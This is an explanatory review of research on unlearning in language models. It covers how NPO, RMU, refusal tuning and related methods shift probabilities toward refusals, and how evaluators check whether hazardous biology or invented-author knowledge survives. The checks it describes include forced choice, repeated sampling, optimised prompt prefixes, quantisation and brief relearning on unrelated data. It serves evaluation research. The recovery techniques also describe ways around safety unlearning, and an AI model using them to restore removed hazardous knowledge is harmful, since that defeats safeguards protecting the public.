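Probabilities add up to 1, so when unlearning makes the forgotten text less probable, other text must become more probable. A model computes a raw score (a "logit") for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. If there are only four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and training lowers the first to 0.1, the combined probability of the other three must rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

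The simplest way is to lower the first token's score by about 2.2 and keep the other scores unchanged. The probabilities of the other three tokens then rise by a total of 0.4, in proportion to their previous values.

Gradient steps do something slightly different. Each small step lowers the first token's score and also raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the likelier alternatives gain more:

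| Token | Before | Only the first score changes | Many small gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

(The last column is rounded.) If the pushing continued at full weight, the fourth token would start to lose probability too, and the second and third would end up with nearly half each. If one of them had started slightly ahead, it would eventually have taken almost all the probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect" and finds that it gets stronger as the suppressed output becomes less likely. *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, makes a similar argument for whole sequences.

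In the example, each score can change without affecting the others. In a real model, the scores all depend on the same weights, so lowering one text's probability can change unrelated outputs in ways the arithmetic doesn't include.

If the second token were "Sorry", the example would show a refusal becoming the top answer even though the loss contains no term for it. But the same mechanism can favour a reworded version of the forgotten answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives a case from TOFU, a benchmark of facts about 200 invented authors. The original model answered that one author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, the probability of that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the model wrote "She mainly writes in English."

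The researchers then tracked groups of alternative replies during training. Gradient ascent and NPO both at first raised the probability of replies that were already likely under the original model, which tended to be the closest in meaning to the forgotten answer. This increase persisted under NPO but later gave way to general collapse under gradient ascent.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that such methods may appear to succeed by redistributing probability instead of removing knowledge. This is a fair warning, but although probability taken from one output must go to others, since probabilities sum to 1, that doesn't determine which ones. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss doesn't constrain the other outputs, so the probability can go to any of them.

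In the NPO models tested on hazardous biology, the probability that unlearning removed from the original answers doesn't seem to have gone to refusals. Gu and colleagues found that their second model (probably Llama-3-8B) declined 5.92% of open-ended questions before unlearning and 0.21% after NPO. Yet the same model chose option E, "I don't know", about 71% of the time. If NPO had made "I don't know" a likely reply, written refusals should have become more common.

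The high refusal rate that Reisizadeh and colleagues found by scoring the text of each option probably has a different cause. NPO's forget set for WMDP is technical prose, so training directly lowers the probability of language like that of the four ordinary answers. The probability of a stock refusal may fall less, as in the earlier example where the refusal scored highest despite becoming less probable. This is an inference, because Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report the log-probabilities.

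*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* proposes a remedy for squeezing that could make refusals even rarer. Its loss suppresses the model's own most likely outputs along with the target text. If the model already tends to decline a hazardous question, "I can't" is among those outputs, so the loss would suppress it too.

### What happens to the scores inside an NPO model

There are two internal measurements to compare with this account. The first is Fan and colleagues' finding that NPO drove the scores of A, B, C and D to similarly low values. The second comes from Gu and colleagues, who measured the entropy of the first token of each reply:

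> entropy = −(*P*₁ log *P*₁ + *P*₂ log *P*₂ + …), summed over the whole vocabulary

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if every token is equally likely. It dropped sharply after gradient ascent and NPO. With these two methods, a few of the ten highest-scoring first tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones, scored far above the rest. The original and RMU models had lower and more even scores.

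A model can give the four answer letters nearly equal scores and still have very low entropy over its whole vocabulary. Suppose it gives a meaningless token a probability of 0.96 and each letter 0.01. The entropy over the whole vocabulary is then only about 0.22, while the entropy over the four letters alone is 1.39, the maximum.

This supports the idea that NPO suppressed the options as a group rather than leaving the model uncertain between them. It also fits the four-token example, in which continued suppression concentrates probability on a few alternatives. But the example suggests that moderate suppression isn't enough to concentrate probability, since entropy was about 1.22 before training and 1.23 when the first token's probability had reached 0.1. Entropy collapses only if training continues well beyond that point.

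Low entropy doesn't by itself rule out real refusal. A model that confidently selected E because it detected that it lacked the answer would also have low entropy, as would one that confidently selected an answer it had learned. The stronger evidence against real refusal comes from replacing and moving the option, which showed that the NPO model's choices hardly depended on its wording.

Gu and colleagues' theoretical explanation is right about gradient ascent but wrong about NPO. They argue that both methods have losses that can grow without limit, so nothing stops the model from drifting to extremes. They say NPO's loss does this as *p* becomes much smaller than *q*, but the formula shows that it goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues designed NPO that way, and they proved for a simple classifier that its distance from the original model grows only logarithmically with the number of steps,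 while gradient ascent's grows linearly.

So the collapse of the NPO models needs another explanation. A small *b* could be one, because it makes the push fade very late. The optimiser may also matter. AdamW, which Zhang and colleagues used, largely cancels the overall scale of the gradients, so a fading weight doesn't necessarily make the steps smaller.

The loss also does not determine which letter a damaged model favours, since GradDiff belongs to the same family and its model almost never selected E. Neither the theory nor the measurements explain the difference.

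### RMU's loss never mentions an output

RMU works on activations. For a hazardous text *x*, let *M*(*x*) be the list of numbers that the new model computes at a chosen layer, *u* a random vector fixed before training and *c* a number that sets its size. The loss is the squared distance

> RMU forget loss = ‖*M*(*x*) − *c* × *u*‖²

averaged over the tokens of the text. If activations consisted of just two numbers, with *M*(*x*) = (1, 3) and *c* × *u* = (4, 5), the loss would be 3² + 2² = 13. Training moves the activations towards (4, 5).

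RMU's forget loss does not depend on the model's output probabilities, so it does not constrain what the later layers predict from the unfamiliar vector they receive. Two RMU runs with different random vectors could therefore reach the same loss but produce models that assign quite different probabilities to "Sorry, I don't know the answer".

There is still a plausible reason to expect the refusal's score to rise relative to the other options. If hazardous questions all produce roughly the same vector, the later layers no longer have information about what was asked. That should make a technical answer much harder to predict but hardly affect a stock phrase like "I don't know".

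The published measurements are compatible with this explanation but don't test it. Fan and colleagues measured the scores of the answer letters, which RMU mostly reordered, and Gu and colleagues reported the ten highest scores. Both sets of scores are for first tokens, not whole sentences. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train several RMU models that differ only in the random vector and score the same refusal sentence with each. If the rate at which the refusal scored highest varied widely between models, much of the 62.5% that Reisizadeh and colleagues found could be due to chance in one run.

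Gu and colleagues' ReVa method comes closest to such a test, because it uses the same kind of loss but replaces the random vector with a refusal direction. Disrupting this model's activations with RMU alone did not make written refusals more common. The model refused 1.36% of open-ended questions, compared with 1.85% before RMU. Using ReVa afterwards to push the activations in a refusal direction raised the rate to about 61%.

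The order of the two methods mattered. When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa to the original model without RMU, the model refused only 2.43% of the questions and its accuracy stayed at 64.73%. The refusal direction seems to work only after something has disrupted the model's normal processing of the subject. It is less clear whether the model has to lose knowledge, because RMU may disrupt access to knowledge that is still there.

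### Refusal tuning rewards the phrase itself

With refusal tuning, there is no mystery about why a refusal scores well. The basic loss is

> refusal-tuning loss = −log P(refusal phrase | forget-set question)

Training lowers the loss by making every token of the refusal phrase more probable after a question about the forgotten material. The forgotten answer doesn't appear in the loss.

This matters most when the added option resembles a phrase used in training. In the earlier invented example, before unlearning, the correct answer had a total log-probability of −8.0 and the eight-token refusal had −12.0. If refusal tuning raised the refusal's average from −1.5 to −0.9 per token, its total would rise to −7.2, making it the highest-scoring option even if the probability of the correct answer had not changed. A test that used the training phrase as its fifth option would largely measure how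 well the model had learned that phrase.

Gu and colleagues' version of IDK+AP is the opposite case. Despite the method's name, the ten refusal phrases in their training data were of the type "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." These express unwillingness rather than ignorance and share little wording with "I don't know". The model also had to answer the test with a letter, which the training never rewarded. It is unsurprising, then, that it selected E on only 9.77% of questions, and this rate is weak evidence of how often it would decline in its own words.

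Researchers could measure the effect of matching wording by offering the same model two refusals in turn, one copied from the training data and one that says the same thing in different words. If the copied refusal scored much higher, that would mean its score was due mainly to its exact wording.

Refusal tuning can also cause refusals on questions unrelated to the forget set. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know", either directly or through DPO, tended to say it in response to common-sense questions too. The loss affects how much damage this does. DPO only requires the refusal to become more probable relative to the forgotten answer, while IDK+AP pushes the refusal's own probability as high as possible. Fan and colleagues suspected that this stricter target was harming their IDK+AP model, so they first trained it with DPO for a few epochs. The model kept more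 of its general ability and still unlearned effectively. This supports their explanation, though they tried it on only one pair of methods.

### Refusal without any refusal in the training data

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that removing knowledge can lead a model to refuse. Its method, DF-MCQ, trains a model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability, without ever showing the model a refusal.

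To make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget a real person, they had the model write 20 passages about that person and generated 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions from them. The loss has two parts, both using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

> loss = KL(letter probabilities ‖ equal probabilities), on questions about the target person
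> + KL(letter probabilities ‖ original model's letter probabilities), on questions about other people

The training doesn't require the correct answers, because it flattens whatever preference the model has. The second part discourages the shortcut of giving flat answers to every question.

Sun and colleagues tested the results on ten people, two at a time:

| Model | Refusals on open-ended questions | Accuracy, five options | Entropy over the options |
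|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 74.26% | 0.18 |
| WHP+ | 9.23% | 36.73% | 1.10 |
| DF-MCQ | 92.72% | 18.86% | 1.61 |

WHP+ trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name swapped in, so the model tends to give false answers. NPO also produced no refusals here. With DF-MCQ, the model typically replied that it couldn't find any information on the person. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved similarly, refusing 88.17% of the time.

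The entropy of 1.61 is less impressive than it looks because training aimed for that value. With five options, the first part of the loss equals 1.61 minus the entropy. The refusals are more interesting because the training questions asked only for letters. Sun and colleagues think that losing the knowledge was the easiest way for the model to spread its probability evenly across the options on hundreds of different questions. The model could then respond as it normally does to questions about an unfamiliar person.

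But the refusals were partly a result of tuning. After each training epoch, the researchers asked the model to write about the target person and adjusted the learning rate so that it would refuse. The 92.72% therefore shows that flattening can produce refusals, but not that it usually will.

The removal may also have been incomplete and imprecise. When the DF-MCQ model was limited to yes or no, it answered yes to 77.6% of true statements about the forgotten people and to between 58% and 66% of false ones. This gap could be chance, since the test had only 23 true statements, or it could reflect guessing, since Sun and colleagues note that a name can hint at a nationality. Accuracy also fell from 76.73% to 63.19% on multiple-choice questions about related topics that the model was supposed to remember.

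Flattening a model's predictions doesn't always lead to refusal. Gu and colleagues tested ME+GD, a method that maximises entropy over the whole vocabulary on the forget set, using Zephyr-7B and WMDP's biology questions. The model refused 3.58% of open-ended questions and selected the added refusal option 9.21% of the time. The models and subjects differ too much to compare these results directly with DF-MCQ's. Still, chat models are often trained on examples in which the right reply to an unknown name is that they have no information, and they may have no equally well-trained reply to a question about a virus.

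DF-MCQ would probably score poorly on a five-option refusal test. Sun and colleagues' questions had no refusal option, and the loss trains the model to spread probability evenly across the answer letters. If the model did the same with a list ending in "E. I don't know", E would get about a fifth of the probability. The model could then decline over 90% of questions in its own words but select the refusal option only about as often as random guessing would.

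### Training erasure and refusal together

Yang and colleagues' method tries to get both results on purpose. It relies on a quantity called free energy, computed from the scores *z* of all the tokens that could come next:

> energy = −log(*e*^*z*₁ + *e*^*z*₂ + …)

(The full formula also includes a temperature, set to 1 here.) Energy is low when at least one token has a high score, which Yang and colleagues interpret as the model having an answer ready. Their training loss penalises forget-set text whose energy is too low and ordinary text whose energy is too high. In the original model, the energy of the higher-scoring half of the vocabulary sets the limit for ordinary text, and the energy of the lower-scoring half sets the limit for forget-set text.

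The refusal comes later, when the trained model writes a reply. Software averages the highest energies among the reply's tokens and, if the average is above a threshold, replaces the reply with a refusal picked at random from a list of templates. On TOFU, this caught every forget-set question in Llama-3.1-8B, even when the researchers used jailbreak prompts.

So the training prepares the model for refusal but doesn't teach it to refuse. A high refusal rate from this system would show that the software can tell forget-set questions from others, but not whether the model would choose "I don't know" if offered it, which Yang and colleagues didn't test.

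High energy also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If every token's score fell by 10, the energy would rise by 10, but softmax would give the same probabilities, so the model would answer as before. In principle, a model could satisfy the forget-set part of the loss this way without forgetting anything.

The WMDP results suggest that training did more than change the scores uniformly. A uniform change couldn't have lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.6% to 25.7%. Its MMLU score also fell, from 58.5% to 52.6%. An evaluation that counted both the lower biology score and the refusals as forgetting would mix evidence about the model itself with evidence about the threshold.

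## Checking for remaining knowledge outside the five-option test

How often a model chooses "I don't know" doesn't show whether it could have answered those questions. Researchers have looked for remaining knowledge by removing that option, having the model answer without any options, asking the same question many times, and altering the prompt or the weights. These tests can give different results for the same model, so it matters what each one can detect.

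### Taking the refusal away

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* that a model can refuse every question and still retain many of the answers. They took models that handle both images and text and trained them on invented people, each with a biography and a picture of a face. They then tried to make one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, forget 5% of those people.

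Two of the set-ups were controls that left the weights unchanged. One only added an instruction to reply "I don't know". The other, called steering, pushed the activations in a refusal direction while the model ran. The paper's own method, FASD, changes the weights. It lowers the probability of the words that give away the answer and trains the model to imitate the refusals of a copy instructed to profess ignorance.

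Each model answered 120 questions about the forgotten people, first when it could refuse and then in a forced choice, where only the scores of the four letters counted.

| Model | Refusals | Accuracy when free to refuse | Forced-choice accuracy | Forced-choice accuracy on refused questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 61.7% | 64.2% | – |
| Instruction to refuse | 100% | 0% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
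| Steering | 92.5% | 0% | 45.8% | 45.0% |
| FASD | 70% | 5% | 15.8% | 16.7% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. It corresponds to *b* in the earlier formula for five-option tests, although these models had no fifth option to select and instead refused in their written answers.

The refusal rate of the model instructed to refuse would suggest that it had forgotten everything. Its forced-choice score shows that knowledge remained, but understates how much. Accuracy fell by 21 percentage points even though the weights, and therefore the knowledge, hadn't changed. Under the earlier guessing model, that fall would mean the share of known answers had dropped from 52% to 24%. The instruction to refuse probably interfered with the choice of letter. A forced-choice score well above chance is therefore good evidence of remaining knowledge, but the size of a fall in the score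 is a poor measure of how much knowledge was lost.

Chen and colleagues also report an "honest refusal" score, the share of all questions that a model both refuses and gets wrong when forced to answer. FASD scores 58.3% and the instruction to refuse scores 56.7%, so this measure barely distinguishes a method that changed the weights from one that removed nothing. Accuracy on the refused questions differs much more, at 17% for FASD and 43% for the instruction.

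For a five-option test, asking the refused questions again without the refusal option is the cheapest check to add.

### Where the correct answer ranks

A model can also score low on a forced-choice test and still have the knowledge. If it gives the correct option the lowest of the four scores on every question, its accuracy is 0%, but anyone who picked its lowest-scoring option each time would get 100%. The correct answer is just as easy to recover if it always ranks second, or always ranks third. The ranking contains no information about the correct answer only if that answer takes each of the four ranks about equally often, with no pattern across questions.

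Chen and colleagues therefore recorded the place of the correct answer for each of the 120 questions:

| Model | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77 | 31 | 11 | 1 |
| FASD | 19 | 36 | 36 | 29 |
| Expected from random ranking | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

After FASD, the correct answer ranked last about as often as it would by chance, so the method hadn't simply reversed the ranking. The correct answer's average place moved from 1.47 to 2.63, where random ranking gives 2.5. It ranked first only 19 times, which is suspiciously few, since random ranking would produce so low a number only about 1% of the time. But exploiting this pattern would gain little. Always choosing the second-ranked option gives 30% accuracy, and guessing among all but the top-ranked option gives about 28%. With 120 questions, neither is clearly different from the 25% expected by chance.

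The model probably ranked the correct answer first so rarely partly because of a bias toward certain answer letters. The researchers asked each question four times, rotating the options so that each appeared once at A, B, C and D. Average accuracy was then 27.7%, compared with 56.0% before unlearning. Rotation alone had raised the FASD model's score from 15.8% to almost exactly chance.

This still doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. On reworded questions about the same people, with altered pictures, the FASD model got 40% right, compared with 60.8% before unlearning. That score was lower than those of the other methods tested on this model, but it is well above chance, even if a face helps a model guess some answers.

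The researchers also trained versions of FASD with one part removed. Forced-choice accuracy was 50.0% with only refusal training and 58.3% with only answer suppression. If suppression erased the knowledge, it should have done so even without refusal training. So part of FASD's low forced-choice score may come from refusal training interfering with the model's choice of letter, as the plain instruction to refuse did.

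A damaged model can also rank options at random, so the test needs a control with questions about people the model was supposed to remember. FASD passes this control, since it still ranked the correct answer first on 63% of 2,364 such questions. An NPO model would need the same control, especially because its letter scores are so low and close together that small differences could decide the ranks.

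### What the model writes without options

Open-ended questions have no option letters, and a model is much less likely to answer them correctly by guessing. Fan and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct open-ended WMDP questions and used a separate language model to judge whether each reply implied the correct answer. The entailment score is the share of replies that did. The researchers showed Llama two examples of the desired answer format before each question so that badly formatted replies wouldn't be mistaken for forgetting.

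| Model | Entailment score | Score with GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.01 |

ELM trains a model to write as if it had been prompted to be a novice in the subject, and DPO here trains it to prefer a refusal. The two judges scored the methods somewhat differently but ranked them in nearly the same order, so the large differences between methods don't depend on the choice of judge.

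The RMU model's four-option accuracy was only 27%, close to the 25% expected by chance. Under the simple guessing model, that means it knew about 3% of the answers. Yet its written replies implied the right answer almost a quarter as often as the original model's did. Writing may bring out knowledge that comparing answer letters misses, or the model may have worked out some answers from ordinary biology. Testing a model that had never seen the hazardous material would show how many answers can be worked out that way, but the comparison doesn't include one.

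The lowest scores in the table have different causes. IDK+AP teaches a model to decline questions, so the model can fail to state an answer that it would still choose from a list. NPO's score is low at least partly because the model's replies are often meaningless.

To see how much the loss of general ability matters, it helps to look at another model that Fan and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-14B:

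| Measure | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, four options | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, entailment score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 72% | 76% |
| School mathematics, written answers | 0% | 90% |
| Following instructions | 14% | 45% |

The two models have similar multiple-choice scores, but the NPO model couldn't solve any of the mathematics problems in writing. Its failure to write down a biology fact is therefore weak evidence that it had forgotten the fact.

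A high entailment score on questions where a model chose "I don't know" would be strong evidence that it didn't choose that option out of ignorance. A low score would be much weaker evidence that the model lacked the knowledge, unless the same model wrote sensible answers to harmless questions of similar difficulty.

### Whether a written refusal lasts

Refusal tuning can increase refusals without lowering accuracy. After Gu and colleagues applied IDK+AP to their second model (probably Llama-3-8B), it refused 15.0% of open-ended questions, up from 5.9%. Its four-option accuracy stayed at about 71%, so almost all its knowledge was still available. Zephyr-7B also refused more often after IDK+AP, and its accuracy stayed high.

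They then tested whether refusals would last. Whenever a model declined, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and told it to reply only yes or no. A "yes" or a new refusal counted as standing firm. These are the results for Zephyr-7B:

| Model | Declined at first | Declined and stood firm | Share of refusals that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
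| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| RMU, then refusal tuning | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |

For the IDK+AP version of the second model, only 35% of refusals lasted.

Gu and colleagues take the collapse after refusal tuning as a sign that the refusals were superficial. That seems right as a description of the behaviour, but it is weak evidence about what the model knows. A model that answers "no" has only withdrawn its claim to be sure; it hasn't given the answer and may not know it. The measure is also open to the same kind of bias as a fixed option E, because a model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score. Asking the same follow-up after questions the model had answered would show how much of the result comes from a general preference for one word. RMU's 14% is even weaker evidence, since it is based on about 16 refusals.

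In a longer test that came closer to repeating the question, the researchers asked the ReVa model reworded follow-ups for five rounds. Its refusal rate fell from 64.0% to 51.5%, 41.2%, 31.8% and 25.5%. They don't report how many of the later replies were correct. ReVa's accuracy on the four-option test was only about 31%, so many of those replies may have been made up. To find hidden knowledge, an evaluator would need to grade the answers the model gives after it stops refusing.

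Evaluations should still report how often a model refuses in writing alongside how often it selects the refusal option, because the five-option test can miss written refusals. The model given refusal tuning after RMU declined 63% of open-ended questions but selected the refusal option on only 19% of five-option questions. Neither figure shows whether the model would still refuse after a follow-up question.

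### Asking the same question many times

Reisizadeh and colleagues also used repeated sampling on open-ended questions, generating 200 replies to each. On WMDP, the RMU model leaked almost nothing when sampling was mainly limited to the most likely tokens. With more randomness, it leaked more as the number of replies increased. The NPO model, which wrote gibberish, showed no leakage at any number of replies.

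Random sampling matters because a revealing answer may depend on one unlikely token. For example, in a set of news questions, an unlearned model was supposed to forget that a driving test cost £45.50. In the replies that leaked the price, the first digit had a probability of about 18%, the second 64%, and a later one 86%. Once the model had started the right number, it usually finished it. If the software always picks the most likely token, that first digit may never appear.

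The average over many replies can hide this change. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, one model gave safe replies to 81% of questions when it always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, 10.7% of its replies to those questions leaked the answer. Leakage on the other 19% of questions fell from 100% to 62.4% of replies, so average leakage rose only from 19% to 20.5%.

Lucky guesses count as leaks here too, as they do on a multiple-choice test. TOFU makes it possible to see how many there are, since researchers can train a model on the other authors alone. These are the expected entailment scores of the most revealing reply:

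| Model | 1 reply | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |

After 128 attempts, a model that had never seen the facts was counted as leaking 62% of them, only about 12 points below NPO's 74.5%. Most of NPO's rise from 20.6% to 74.5% would therefore have occurred in such a model too.

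RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly finds replies in which the model leaks answers and trains against them. Its leakage score of 4.1% is excellent if the aim is to keep the answers from users. But an ignorant model would score far higher, so a score this low is the free-text counterpart of always ranking the correct answer last. Either the model can still distinguish the right answers well enough to avoid them, or its replies vary much less than the ignorant model's, and the leakage score can't be used to separate these two explanations.

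Zephyr-7B has no comparable model that lacks the knowledge WMDP tests, so it is unclear how much of RMU's rising leakage came from lucky guesses. A check outside the five-option test would be most useful on the questions where a model had chosen "I don't know". If the model answered those questions correctly much more often than a comparable model without the knowledge, it had retained some of that knowledge despite refusing.

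### What returned after changes to the prompt or weights

Changing the prompt gives mixed results. Chen and colleagues altered the prompts for their FASD model in four ways, and accuracy stayed between 1.7% and 3.9%, slightly below the 5.0% with the ordinary prompt. But most of those prompts still let the model refuse, so the low scores are weaker evidence of forgetting than the forced-choice test. Feng and colleagues tried an optimised prefix on WMDP, and the amount of knowledge that returned depended on whether they compared answer letters or read the model's text.

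Researchers can also use a probe, a simple classifier used to predict an answer from the model's activations. Feng and colleagues cite work by Zora Che and colleagues suggesting that further training usually recovers at least as much knowledge as either prompts or probes.

Further training can restore much of the accuracy lost in unlearning. Jakub Łucki and colleagues trained an RMU model on five examples from outside the forget set, and its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

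But the result depends heavily on the training data. Fan and colleagues trained their unlearned versions of Qwen2.5-14B further on several datasets and measured WMDP accuracy again:

| Further training | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| Mathematics word problems | 60% | 32% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 70% | 35% |
| Whether a film review is positive | 53% | 36% |
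| Texts from the forget set | 69% | 79% |

A failed attempt to recover knowledge is poor evidence that none is left, because the result can depend on the data used. Someone who tried only unrelated data would conclude that RMU had removed the knowledge and NPO had hidden it, but with only the forget set, they would think RMU was the weaker method.

### Do these tests put the knowledge back?

The main objection to recovery tests is that they may teach the model the answers. If so, a high score afterwards wouldn't show that the knowledge had survived unlearning. Feng and colleagues support this objection with two experiments and a calculation.

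In the first experiment, the researchers used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors and tested it on questions about others. Accuracy on the untrained questions rose significantly, even though facts about one invented author should not help with questions about another. The questions must therefore share patterns that a model can learn without knowing the facts.

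The calculation concerns optimised prefixes. Specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes roughly

> 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 100 × 15 = 1,500 bits, which is enough to store the answers in the prefix itself.

A prefix with enough room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The search for the prefix used fewer than ten questions, so most of the answers weren't included, but it also used the original model, which could supply many of them. In their second experiment, the researchers tried to show that a prefix can inject answers into a model. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted, then used it to find a prefix. Adding that prefix raised the accuracy of the ordinary version of the same model from 39.9% to 53.8%. This suggests injection, but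 the ordinary model may have had more knowledge than its 39.9% score reflected, and the prefix may have helped it use that knowledge. The same ambiguity affects the test that this control was meant to explain.

The objection is much weaker for training on unrelated data. Film reviews don't contain facts about viruses, so they can't have taught the NPO model the answers to WMDP questions. The model hadn't simply relearned how to take a multiple-choice test either, since it already scored 72% on MMLU. Some of the gain could come from cues in the wording of the options. *Deep Ignorance* generously estimates that a model without the relevant knowledge could use such cues to score about 49% in biology. That could nearly account for the 53% after film reviews but not for the 70% after the sentence task, so real knowledge probably explains much of the recovery.

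The five-example result is also hard to explain by injection, because a gain of 32.5 percentage points is about 414 questions, and five examples can't contain that many answers. The model might still have learned something about the format from them, so a small part of the gain could come from that rather than from remaining knowledge.

Rounding a model's weights, a routine way to make models smaller, avoids the problem because it adds no text or examples. On a benchmark about the contents of books, Fan and colleagues found that rounding an NPO model's weights to four bits raised its score on the forgotten material from 2.1 to 30.3, so that knowledge must have been in the weights already. On WMDP, the same rounding left NPO's accuracy at 28%, so this method may miss knowledge that other tests detect.

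The objection is strongest for RMU's 79%, because the forget-set texts cover the test's subject. The missing comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge but received the same further training. If that model also reached 79%, the training would have taught the answers. If it reached 45%, most of the 34-point difference would probably be knowledge that RMU had left in place.

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators add as little information as possible. One measure they favour shows how much was added by comparing the length of a text with the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it. A short prompt that yields a long passage can't have supplied the whole passage, so the model must have stored much of it. In earlier work they cite, this ratio didn't change for Harry Potter material after an attempt to unlearn it.

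To run a recovery experiment on a five-option test, researchers would collect the questions on which the model selected the refusal, train the model briefly on unrelated data, and ask those questions again with four options. If accuracy on them rose from, say, 26% to 60%, most of the refusals would have had little to do with missing knowledge. Gu and colleagues left relearning out of their study, and Reisizadeh and colleagues measured refusal selections only once for each model, so nobody has yet published such an experiment for either set of refusals.
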